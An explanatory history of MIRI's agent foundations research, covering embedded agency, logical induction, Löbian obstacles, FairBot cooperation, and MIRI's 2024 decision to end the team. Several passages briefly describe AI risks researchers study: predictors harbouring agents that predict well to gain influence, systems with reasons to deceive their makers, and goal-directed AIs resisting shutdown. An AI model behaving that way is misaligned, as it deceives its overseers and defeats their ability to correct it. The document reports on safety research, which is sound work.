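# Where MIRI's agent foundations researchers went, and what became of their work

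## What agent foundations research was, and who did it at MIRI

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals well. The people who do it hope to make advanced AI understandable and safe. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a future machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, coined the name and made this research its main focus from 2013. It employed a small team to do it until the end of June 2024, when the team left to continue the work independently.

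The researchers thought notions such as "optimisation" and "aiming" a system at a goal were still too muddled to build on, and they did not expect to give engineers a design for a safe machine. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), MIRI called the remedy "deconfusion", which meant getting to the point where one can think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

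In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to lay out the full tree of possible moves and work backwards from the ends. Nobody can build the full tree, but Shannon's solution made clear what a practical program would be approximating.

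### The textbook agent and where it fails

The standard account of a rational agent has few parts. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to the ways the world might be, before any evidence comes in. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent does the act:

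EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8, and staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so the agent takes it.

AIXI, a mathematical ideal proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, takes this account to its limit. Its prior covers every computable environment, meaning every program that could be producing what the agent observes. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none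 of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this matters through two characters. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is an *embedded* agent, meaning that she lives inside the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it. The textbook account fails for her almost immediately.

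The formula above requires the probability of each outcome given each act, which is usually calculated by dividing the probability of the act and outcome together by the probability of the act. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will not do something, she divides zero by zero. She also cannot store a complete and accurate description of a world that contains her, so her prior does not include the true hypothesis, and many of the guarantees for Bayesian learning no longer hold.

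The agent also cannot compute everything, which would be a problem even if it stood outside its world. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since any statement implies every mathematical truth. By the laws of probability, a statement can never be less probable than one that implies it. A perfect Bayesian, unlike a real reasoner, must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2 without doing any calculation.

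For years researchers asserted AIXI's failings more readily than they proved them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove them, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Hutter invented AIXI, so his co-authorship suggests that the criticism of AIXI was fair.

### MIRI's technical agenda

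MIRI published its research agenda in December 2014, with six supporting papers. It began calling the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one on machine learning, according to a later update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). By then, MIRI planned for the second agenda to take about half of its researchers' time, according to its *New paper* (2016).

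Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that were more relevant to safety than to making machines intelligent, and that people could not safely leave to machines. They excluded program verification, though it is important, because it was already an active field. They included the last criterion because nobody should ask a system that has reasons to deceive its makers to work out how to remove those reasons.

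The largest part of the agenda concerns how to build an agent that reliably pursues any goal at all, and it has four topics.

- Realistic world-models: what is the learning problem for an agent that its own environment computes? There is also a puzzle about goals. If someone tells a machine to make diamond, and defines diamond by its atoms, what should the machine look for once its best physics no longer has atoms at the bottom?
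- Decision theory: how should an agent evaluate acts that it will not in fact take? Two identical programs playing a prisoner's dilemma are bound to choose alike, yet standard causal reasoning holds the other program's choice fixed and recommends betrayal to both.
- Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner assign probabilities to facts that it could in principle deduce but has not had time to?
- Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how can an agent trust a successor cleverer than itself, when it cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do?

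The rest of the agenda covers machines that accept correction from their programmers and machines that learn what people value. Soares and Fallenstein gave these topics less space because they had found fewer questions in them that anyone could work on yet.

### Löb's theorem

A theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle in several of these topics. It applies to formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it already proves P.

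Suppose a machine that reasons by formal proof is to build a successor that follows the same rules. To show that the successor's proofs are safe to act on, the machine must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. For this it needs "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem it would then prove every P, including the false ones. A consistent machine therefore cannot prove this for every statement even when the successor is an exact copy of itself, let alone something stronger. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. Researchers say that a property *tiles* if agents that have it choose successors that keep it, and the obstacle hinders tiling for agents that rely on proof.

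Löb's theorem also interferes with ordinary choices. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the five is better, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". Suppose P is provable. Then the agent, given enough time, finds the proof and takes the five. The first half of P is true because the agent got $5. The second half is true because the agent did not take the ten, and in logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. An agent with enough time to find that proof therefore takes the five, and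 more time does not help it.

Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that no practical AI system chooses by searching for proofs. They replied that many of the same obstacles had turned up in early attempts to replace proof with probability. Their reply is a reason to take the obstacle seriously, but it doesn't settle how much the obstacle affects systems that learn from data and never state their rules of inference.

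### Embedded agency

In 2017 MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant reorganized the agenda under four headings, which he and Abram Demski then explained in *Embedded Agency*. *Decision theory* is about how an agent should choose when its own choice is a fact about the world. *Embedded world-models* is about how an agent can represent a world too large to hold in its mind. *Robust delegation* is about how an agent can create a more intelligent successor, or become one, without losing its original goals. *Subsystem alignment* is about how to stop an agent's parts from working against it or each other.

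Much of this is the 2014 material in a new order. Robust delegation, for instance, covers Vingean reflection, learning values and accepting correction. The main addition is subsystem alignment. An agent that wants to save the world might start a subprocess whose only goal is to make money, and the subprocess might propose plans that make money by wrecking the world. An agent could also create such a subprocess by accident, because any search through a rich enough space of possible solutions may find something that does its own optimising. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes the turn towards this problem as one of the year's larger research shifts. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the four headings are different views of a single problem.

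### Logical induction

When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, he gave mathematicians some reason to be more confident in the twin prime conjecture. Probability theory can't be used to work out how much more confident they should have become, for the reason illustrated by the digit of π above. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a partial answer, which became the best-known example of success in this field.

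"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 50% will buy or sell its share at 50 cents. Each day a slow deductive process proves a few more theorems, and the reasoner posts new prices. Traders bet against the reasoner, each using a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for efficiency. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

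Suppose a reasoner sets prices for shares in the claims "the nth digit of π is a 7" for larger and larger n, and each share goes on sale before anyone has had time to calculate the digit. If the price stays at 50 cents, a trader who knows only that about one digit in ten is a 7 can sell a share of each claim, collecting 50 cents every time and paying out a dollar one time in ten. The trader gains an average of 40 cents a share, indefinitely. If the price stays at 2 cents, the trader can buy instead and gain about 8 cents a share. To avoid being exploited this way, the reasoner has to settle on prices near 10 cents, which matches the common-sense probability of one in ten. This assumes that distant digits are hard to predict. If they could be guessed quickly, some trader would do so and the prices would have to follow.

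"Logical Induction" proves that a computable algorithm can meet this standard, and that many other good properties follow from the standard alone. A logical inductor's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and they pick up patterns among mathematical facts long before deduction confirms them. Logical inductors also come to trust their future beliefs over their present ones without paradox. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust for an agent that relies on proof, so the result was also progress on a second problem.

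Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account "ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes resources, makes no decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. MIRI nonetheless rated its own 2016 work on world-models a 5, on a scale where 5 means sizable progress, after predicting a 3. It rated the next year's work a 2. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, provided better evidence that the idea could be applied outside its original setting when she used it to build a method for predicting sequences that have nothing to do with logic.

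Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor wrote the paper. Soares stayed at MIRI and became its president. The other four have left, at different times and for different work.

### The researchers

Most of the arrival dates come from MIRI's own pages. The core team had three research fellows when the summer 2015 fundraiser began, and MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) names the people who joined them over the following months. MIRI's *September 2015 newsletter* (2015) lists Critch as the fifth fellow. MIRI confirmed Garrabrant's arrival that December. A second wave began when MIRI hired two mathematicians from Google (MIRI 2017). Benson-Tilsen's date comes from MIRI's *Our Team*. The only source for Soares's arrival is an undated MIRI notice announcing him together with Fallenstein.

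| Researcher | Start at MIRI | Dated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | co-founder | MIRI, team page |
| Benya Fallenstein | March 2014 | MIRI, August 2015 |
| Nate Soares | after a December 2013 workshop | MIRI, undated notice |
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | MIRI, August 2015 |
| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | MIRI, August 2015 |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | MIRI, August 2015 |
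| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | MIRI, December 2015 |
| Ryan Carey (assistant fellow) | mid-2016 | MIRI, March 2017 |
| Sam Eisenstat | April 2017 | MIRI, March 2017 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | April 2017 | MIRI, March 2017 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | June 2017 | MIRI, team page |
| Abram Demski | 2017 | MIRI, review of 2017 |

Mihály Bárász, lead author on an early paper about cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, accepted a post at MIRI in 2015 and then postponed it to 2016. He probably never took it up, since Carey is the only person on MIRI's list of research fellows hired between 2015 and the spring of 2017. Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton also joined in 2017, but as engineers for other projects (MIRI 2017).

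Some people did related work without being on MIRI's staff. MIRI listed Kosoy and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong as research associates, and it later helped fund the two-person laboratory that Kosoy formed with Alex Appel.

It is unclear exactly who was on the Agent Foundations team when it ended. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter named only Garrabrant "and others". Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, confirmed that he had lost his job with the rest. The team page still listed Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski as research staff in December 2024, months after the team ended, so it is better evidence of who had worked at MIRI than of who was there at the end.

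## How MIRI moved away from the work and ended the team, 2017 to 2024

MIRI ended the agent foundations team in 2024, seven years after the work had stopped being its main bet. Early in 2017, the senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, was probably closer than they had believed. One reason they gave in *2017 Updates and Strategy* was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Within a few months, it had gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest, using fairly general methods and a lot of computing power. If existing techniques could do that, AGI might require fewer new ideas. The staff disagreed on dates, and collectively they still saw a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

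Forecasts like these matter to slow theoretical research because a result that arrives after AGI can't help anyone build it safely. MIRI decided to spend much of 2017 exploring new kinds of safety research, began hiring software engineers, and planned to keep the exploratory work private at least until late that year. Soares also lowered his expectations for the public research. He predicted that progress on Vingean reflection would fall from 4 in 2016 to 1 in 2017 on MIRI's five-point scale. His highest prediction for any topic was a 3, for decision theory.

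Jessica Taylor, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant nonetheless continued their theoretical work, studying a danger in predictors of the kind AIXI uses. Some of the programs that such a predictor considers could contain agents with their own goals. Such an agent might predict well for a while to gain influence over whoever relies on the predictions.

In decision theory, MIRI's researchers were replacing proof with probability. If an agent always does the opposite of what it predicts it will do, any definite prediction it makes is wrong. But if it gives each of two acts a probability of one half, and tosses a coin whenever its prediction is exactly balanced, the prediction is right. Mathematicians call a value that reproduces itself in this way a fixed point. Most of the recent progress on Vingean reflection had come from methods that combine fixed points with probability.

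### The engineering push

In November 2018 MIRI outlined its new directions, which grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote much of the announcement. The boldest aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning, in which a computer measures a system's errors, adjusts the numbers inside the system to reduce them, and repeats. Gradient descent works on a huge range of tasks, but nobody designs the result, and it is hard to tell what the finished system is aiming at. MIRI wanted a method that was just as general but whose products people could understand from the start. It did not have to be faster or cheaper, and Soares warned that it would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon.

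MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that people could clearly follow inside a machine. It planned experiments on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what its makers intend. These would study deeper problems than researchers had yet put into software.

The new work appealed to MIRI partly because it seemed easier to staff. Agent foundations had moved only as fast as MIRI could find a rare kind of mathematician, but MIRI believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the new work. It consisted of building software to test ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

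Soares described all this as a new approach to the old problem, and he said that embedded agency remained a major focus alongside it. The two lines of work sometimes overlapped. While working on the new one, he came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and he promised a paper on it "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

### Private by default

In the same announcement, MIRI said most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

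Soares worried mainly that a better understanding of minds might help people build dangerous ones sooner. He explained this with two pieces of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so that the user knows how large the error could be. Nobody will ever use it to speed up a calculation. If MIRI's discoveries were like interval arithmetic, it should publish them as widely as possible. But probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it does not classify photographs by itself. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own ideas would resemble, and it could not take an idea back once it was out.

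Soares also had more practical reasons for keeping research private. Researchers tended to avoid thinking of ideas that they feared might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Writing papers took time, and few outsiders wanted half-formed ideas. Soares thought that MIRI's work was still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism, which filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

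MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit people, get criticism from researchers elsewhere and persuade donors that the work was worth funding. Soares hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing down researchers outside MIRI. He expected MIRI to suffer the other drawbacks in full.

The argument about dangerous ideas is weakest if AGI is near, since new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. Soares granted this but kept the policy, because his colleagues disagreed about when AGI would arrive and he did not want a rule that was safe only if it came soon. The argument still fits poorly with the forecasts that had led MIRI to change direction.

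### The verdict of 2020

Because of the policy, outsiders had to rely on MIRI's own account of how the new directions were going. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. He was sure, though, that the pace was too slow for a field working to a deadline. Some staff left for other work, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments.

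MIRI spent a little over $7.4M in 2020, more than four times its $1.75M budget for 2016, though some of the 2020 spending went on moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave $4.38M that year. Another $903,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants paid mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, and about $1.1M came from other donors.

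When some readers took the statement to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations, its staff clarified that it was scaling back the directions it had begun in 2017 and continuing the older theoretical work. The public research that MIRI found most interesting that year was theoretical. Garrabrant had published Cartesian frames, which treat the line between an agent and its environment as something the observer draws, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had published infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be false.

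The theorists outlasted the engineering project that had displaced them, but did not regain their old standing. Soares and his colleagues were as pessimistic about other approaches to alignment as about their own. One plan they considered was to have MIRI host many different lines of research, with some exchange of ideas between them.

In 2022, a MIRI staff member said that MIRI had no organisational plan for solving alignment. Its researchers followed their own paths, and the leadership saw none promising enough to concentrate on. The staff member said that an idea with a "tiny scrap of hope" deserved funding, at MIRI or elsewhere, and that MIRI would put everything it had into an idea with a significant amount of hope.

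On the same account, Garrabrant saw even "Embedded Agency" less as an agenda than as a cluster of related puzzles. The team therefore had little central direction to lose in 2024, though it did have salaries and colleagues to lose. MIRI, which provided them, thought it was as good a place as any for the work, but no better.

### Policy comes first

In 2023 MIRI came to consider advocacy more hopeful than research. Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of large new AI systems, and the public took the argument more seriously than MIRI had expected. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That December, MIRI's Malo Bourgon attended a Senate forum, which the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

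Forecasts of when AGI would arrive had shortened again over the same period. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about how many years away they expected AGI to be. The median answer was nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years, raised by one researcher's answer of 52.

Bourgon, by then chief executive, set out the resulting strategy in January 2024. MIRI would try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and would explain the danger to the public to support that aim. It would also keep funding a portfolio of research, but with a lower priority, because it doubted that alignment research could succeed in time unless governments gave it more time. In April Harlan Stewart, who had just joined MIRI to run its newsletter, wrote that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes. It was also starting a research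 team on the technical side of AI regulation, which had two members and planned to have between five and eight by the end of the year.

According to a note in the January strategy, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to enhance the human mind first, perhaps by running copies of brains on computers, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who would result. Someone who believes this has less reason to fund alignment theory such as agent foundations now, even if the theorists are good.

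One person at MIRI disagreed with putting policy first, and argued in a note in the same document that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. They wanted to aim more of the research at regulation, and suggested work the theorists might do under the new strategy, such as using the experience of agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks for regulation. Five months after the note appeared, MIRI announced that the team would leave.

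### The decision of June 2024

MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" and turned to other priorities.

MIRI's leadership had explored various alternatives. The two it named were changing what the team worked on and making the team an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with restricted funding. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a project without its own charity, and restricted funds can be spent only on the purpose the donor chose. MIRI already had such an arrangement with AI Impacts, a small group that researches the future of AI. MIRI's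 only stated reason for rejecting both alternatives was that parting ways made the most sense.

The stated reason was about time and is compatible with a high opinion of the research. MIRI called the team's work "stellar" and a true attempt at one of humanity's most important problems. In 2020 Soares had concluded that a particular project had mostly failed, but in 2024 MIRI cited no failed theorem or abandoned line of work. It based its case on how long the theory would need compared with how long remained, and the public had only two people's judgement for both estimates.

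Those two people mattered so much because of how MIRI ran its projects. At the end of 2025, an employee reflecting on MIRI's record wrote that particular people and groups within it championed each project, and that a project had almost no chance unless somebody with a clear and ambitious vision owned it. The team had good researchers, but from 2022 at the latest it had no champion in the leadership who thought its work could succeed in time.

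### Whether money forced the decision

MIRI was not short of money. In a December update, MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4M and $7.7M a year from 2019 to 2023. It expected to spend $5.6M in 2024 and end the year with about $16M in reserve, enough to fund its growing plans for just over two years. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019.

The December figures are slightly better than the outlook the leadership had in June. Earlier in 2024 MIRI had expected its reserves to fall below two years' spending, the minimum it generally aimed for, by the end of the year. They stayed above that minimum because MIRI spent less than planned and its investments did well. The team's departure may account for some of the lower spending.

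MIRI has not said what the team cost. Suppose it had five members, each costing $250,000 a year with overheads. Keeping them would have added $1.25M to the $6.5M to $7M that MIRI expected to spend in 2025, and taken about $0.6M from its reserves in the second half of 2024. The remaining $15.4M would have lasted between 1.9 and 2.0 years. MIRI chose to spend the money on the work in which it had more hope, but on these assumed numbers it could have kept the team by expanding its communications and governance staff less or accepting a smaller safety margin.

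MIRI's leadership considered fiscal sponsorship and decided against it, which suggests more strongly than the accounts do that money was not the main obstacle. Donors who believed in agent foundations would have paid for the work through restricted funds, and MIRI would have supplied little more than administration, so the arrangement would have removed most of any financial obstacle. Changing course was also a financial risk, since MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research would pay for advocacy.

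Money became tighter later. At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, after spending about $7.1M that year, and it expected to have $10M left without donations. It asked for $6M, including up to $1.6M in matching funds from SFF. In its June update, *Announcing* (2026), MIRI reported generous donations that would allow bolder plans.

### Who does the research during a pause?

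People who followed MIRI's work questioned the decision as soon as they read the newsletter. They asked why MIRI would stop hosting alignment researchers if it wanted governments to pause AI development so that people had time to work on alignment. The objection is strongest against MIRI's refusal to act as fiscal sponsor, since sponsorship would not have required MIRI to change its own priorities. One critic also asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others would make a living.

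Another critic argued that what matters is the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers make progress during it. Neither a ten-year delay in which nobody learns anything nor excellent research with no time to finish achieves anything. This does not by itself show that MIRI should have kept the team. Doubling either factor doubles the product, so an organisation should work on whichever one it can raise by the larger proportion. MIRI believed that very little time remained and that it was unusually well placed to ask for more.

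A member of MIRI's staff replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. The leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the staff member thought the world was better off with this research. MIRI was open to promising projects that suited it, whether or not they needed a pause to pay off.

That reply answers the charge that MIRI had lost interest in alignment altogether. It does not explain why MIRI judged this research by "the relevant timeframes" when a successful halt would lengthen them. The belief that cleverer successors should do the work partly explains this, but the critics had anticipated it, arguing that even cleverer people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible to start from. The reply also does not explain why MIRI refused to act as sponsor. A sponsor takes on legal responsibilities,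 gives up some of its managers' time, and has its name attached to the project. Any of these might have influenced MIRI's decision, but it has not said so.

The harm from the decision depends largely on whether the researchers could continue their work elsewhere. MIRI lost little by letting them go if other donors took over their funding, but if they had to take unrelated jobs, a pause might begin with fewer people ready to use it. Agent foundations depends heavily on a few people who have spent years on the same problems, so nobody could quickly hire replacements once governments had agreed to a pause.

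Separation could also benefit the researchers. One supporter thought the decision a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it, arguing that the theory should be ready in case AI systems became able to help with alignment research. After talking to the team, the supporter came to favour separation and left the letter unpublished. An organisation devoted to agent foundations could choose its own agenda, control its own budget and raise its own money, whereas at MIRI the team answered to people who expected it to fail. Others thought that donors who disliked MIRI's politics would find independent researchers easier to support. These were good arguments for a new institution, which the supporter was already trying to help set up, but much weaker arguments for leaving MIRI before one existed.

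### The alignment research that MIRI kept

MIRI's later accounts of the period differ somewhat on how well the research had gone. In December 2024 MIRI wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. The employee who looked back at the end of 2025 considered the team a clear success for its time, with ideas that had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. These judgements can both be true, since a theory may shape how people think about a problem without bringing them close to solving it. The employee also thought that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Those dates are later than the ones MIRI gives for its engineering directions, so the employee may have meant the last stage of that work or whatever followed it.

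MIRI never stopped alignment research completely. The clearest example is the work of Max Harms, who has been there since 2017 (MIRI, *Max Harms*). He studies corrigibility, the disposition of an AI system to remain under the control of the people who operate it. A system that also has another goal, such as curing a disease, has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot pursue that goal while it is off. Telling it to accept correction as well gives it two conflicting goals. Harms proposes that designers make corrigibility the system's only goal. It would then have no other goal to protect, and people could get useful work from it by giving it instructions.

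Harms's CAST proposal takes up a problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda, but it does not replace the team. In his introduction, *0. CAST*, Harms describes the proposal as his own independent research and warns readers not to assume that MIRI's other researchers endorse it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in October 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found that essentially nobody had built a benchmark, trained a model or published a paper to test the idea in practice. Harms was still looking for collaborators.

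MIRI also helped fund outside research at Kosoy and Appel's laboratory. At the end of 2025, MIRI said it was still doing a small amount of in-house alignment research. There is little sign that this research has grown since. In June 2026, MIRI wrote about a daily AI news service, media appearances and six new papers by its governance team, but mentioned no new alignment results of its own. The latest posts on its blog in autumn 2026 were also about policy and public outreach.

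A former manager of MIRI's communications team went back to technical work. In January 2026 she began studying alignment full time, guided by the independent researcher John Wentworth. She said the world needed both a halt to AI research and a technical solution, since nobody at MIRI wanted to stop the research forever. By then she had left MIRI on good terms and was waiting to hear whether SFF would give her a grant.

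## Researchers who left before the team ended

Three research fellows left MIRI in 2017, seven years before the team ended. Andrew Critch moved to the University of California, Berkeley, and MIRI announced in a July newsletter that Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left. The same newsletter reported MIRI's largest donation to date, $1.01M from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum (MIRI, 2017), so a shortage of money does not explain the departures.

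The three theorists' departures did not shrink the research staff, because Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had just joined full-time. MIRI said its priorities had shifted somewhat with the arrivals and departures. In its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, and expected its budget to rise from about $1.9M in 2017 to $3.5M in 2019.

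### Andrew Critch and programs that read each other's code

Critch joined MIRI in 2015 after earning a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley and working as an algorithmic trader in New York. He had also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on clearer thinking. In 2017 he became a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic group that works on AI safety. He worked there full-time until 2021.

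He took with him a line of research about programs that can read each other's source code. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had funded its central result. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own score by 1 point and lowers the other's by 2. Both therefore have a reason to defect, and both end up with 1 point when they could have had 2.

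The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the game changes if the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. He considered a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither programmer could do better by entering a different program. But if one programmer adds a harmless comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both defect.

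Critch wanted cooperation that did not depend on such details, so he studied a program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because a short proof exists. If the proof system proves only true statements, there is no such proof for a program that defects against FairBot, so FairBot defects too and cannot be exploited.

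The outcome is harder to predict when two FairBots meet. Each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will cooperate, so it looks as though both will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch got the answer wrong at first, and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all either got it wrong too or reached the right answer by an invalid argument.

The two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. The argument is easiest to follow if the FairBots can search through proofs of any length. Let P be the statement "the two FairBots cooperate with each other".

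1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Each FairBot finds the proof, learns from it that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates. P is therefore true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The proof system can establish this for itself, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
5. A proof of P therefore exists. Each FairBot finds it, and they cooperate.

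Step 1 is only a supposition, and neither program trusts the other without proof. The reasoning has the same form as in the five-and-ten problem, where Löb's theorem led an agent to take $5 instead of $10, but here each player gains an extra point from it.

Mihály Bárász, LaVictoire and several colleagues had published results of this kind in 2014. Their agents were purely logical objects that could use proofs of unlimited length, so no physical computer could run them.

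### What the bounded theorem adds

The argument fails at step 4 once the programs have a limit on proof length. Löb's theorem guarantees that P has a proof, but the shortest one might be longer than k characters, in which case both FairBots would defect. Critch needed a version of the theorem that bounded the length of the proof.

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Let f(k) be an allowance, meaning a maximum length for proofs. Critch's theorem applies if the system can prove the following for every k:

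If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

The system then proves p(k) itself for every k above some threshold, provided the allowance f(k) grows fast enough with k. In a proof system designed to make checking easy, growing faster than the logarithm of k is enough. FairBot's allowance is k, which grows much faster.

The logarithm comes from the space it takes to write a number down. One general proof of fixed length covers every large k. Applying it to a particular k adds a few lines that state k, which has about log₂ k binary digits. If k is 10^100, it takes 333 binary digits to write, while each FairBot may search proofs of up to 10^100 characters.

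To prove the theorem, Critch constructs a statement ψ(k) that refers to itself, defined as "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true". Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof. The system can then prove that this short proof exists, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k). "Short" is defined so that the combined proof fits within the allowance, so p(k) is true by the starting assumption. This shows that if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true, which is the statement ψ(k). The system has therefore proved ψ(k). For large k this proof is itself short, for the reason given above, and p(k) follows.

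Critch then extended the result beyond two copies of FairBot. Any two programs will cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, provided that their limits on proof length are high enough and allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. One could be written in Python and the other in C++.

The result is also a problem for causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. If two FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment, the second's answer cannot affect the first's. On causal reasoning, the second should therefore print "defect" and collect 3 points. But the first cooperates only because it has proved that the second will, and no program can defect against a cooperating FairBot, so the second cannot get the 3 points. MIRI's 2014 agenda had raised the same problem for two identical programs, and Critch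 showed that it also arises for programs that are not identical.

Critch's theorem proves that a threshold exists but does not give its size. It also measures a program's resources only by the length of the proofs it can consider, a simplification he acknowledged. A program that tried every possible text of k characters would need time that grows exponentially with k. The theorem therefore shows that programs with finite resources can cooperate in this way, but it does not establish whether the computation would be practical.

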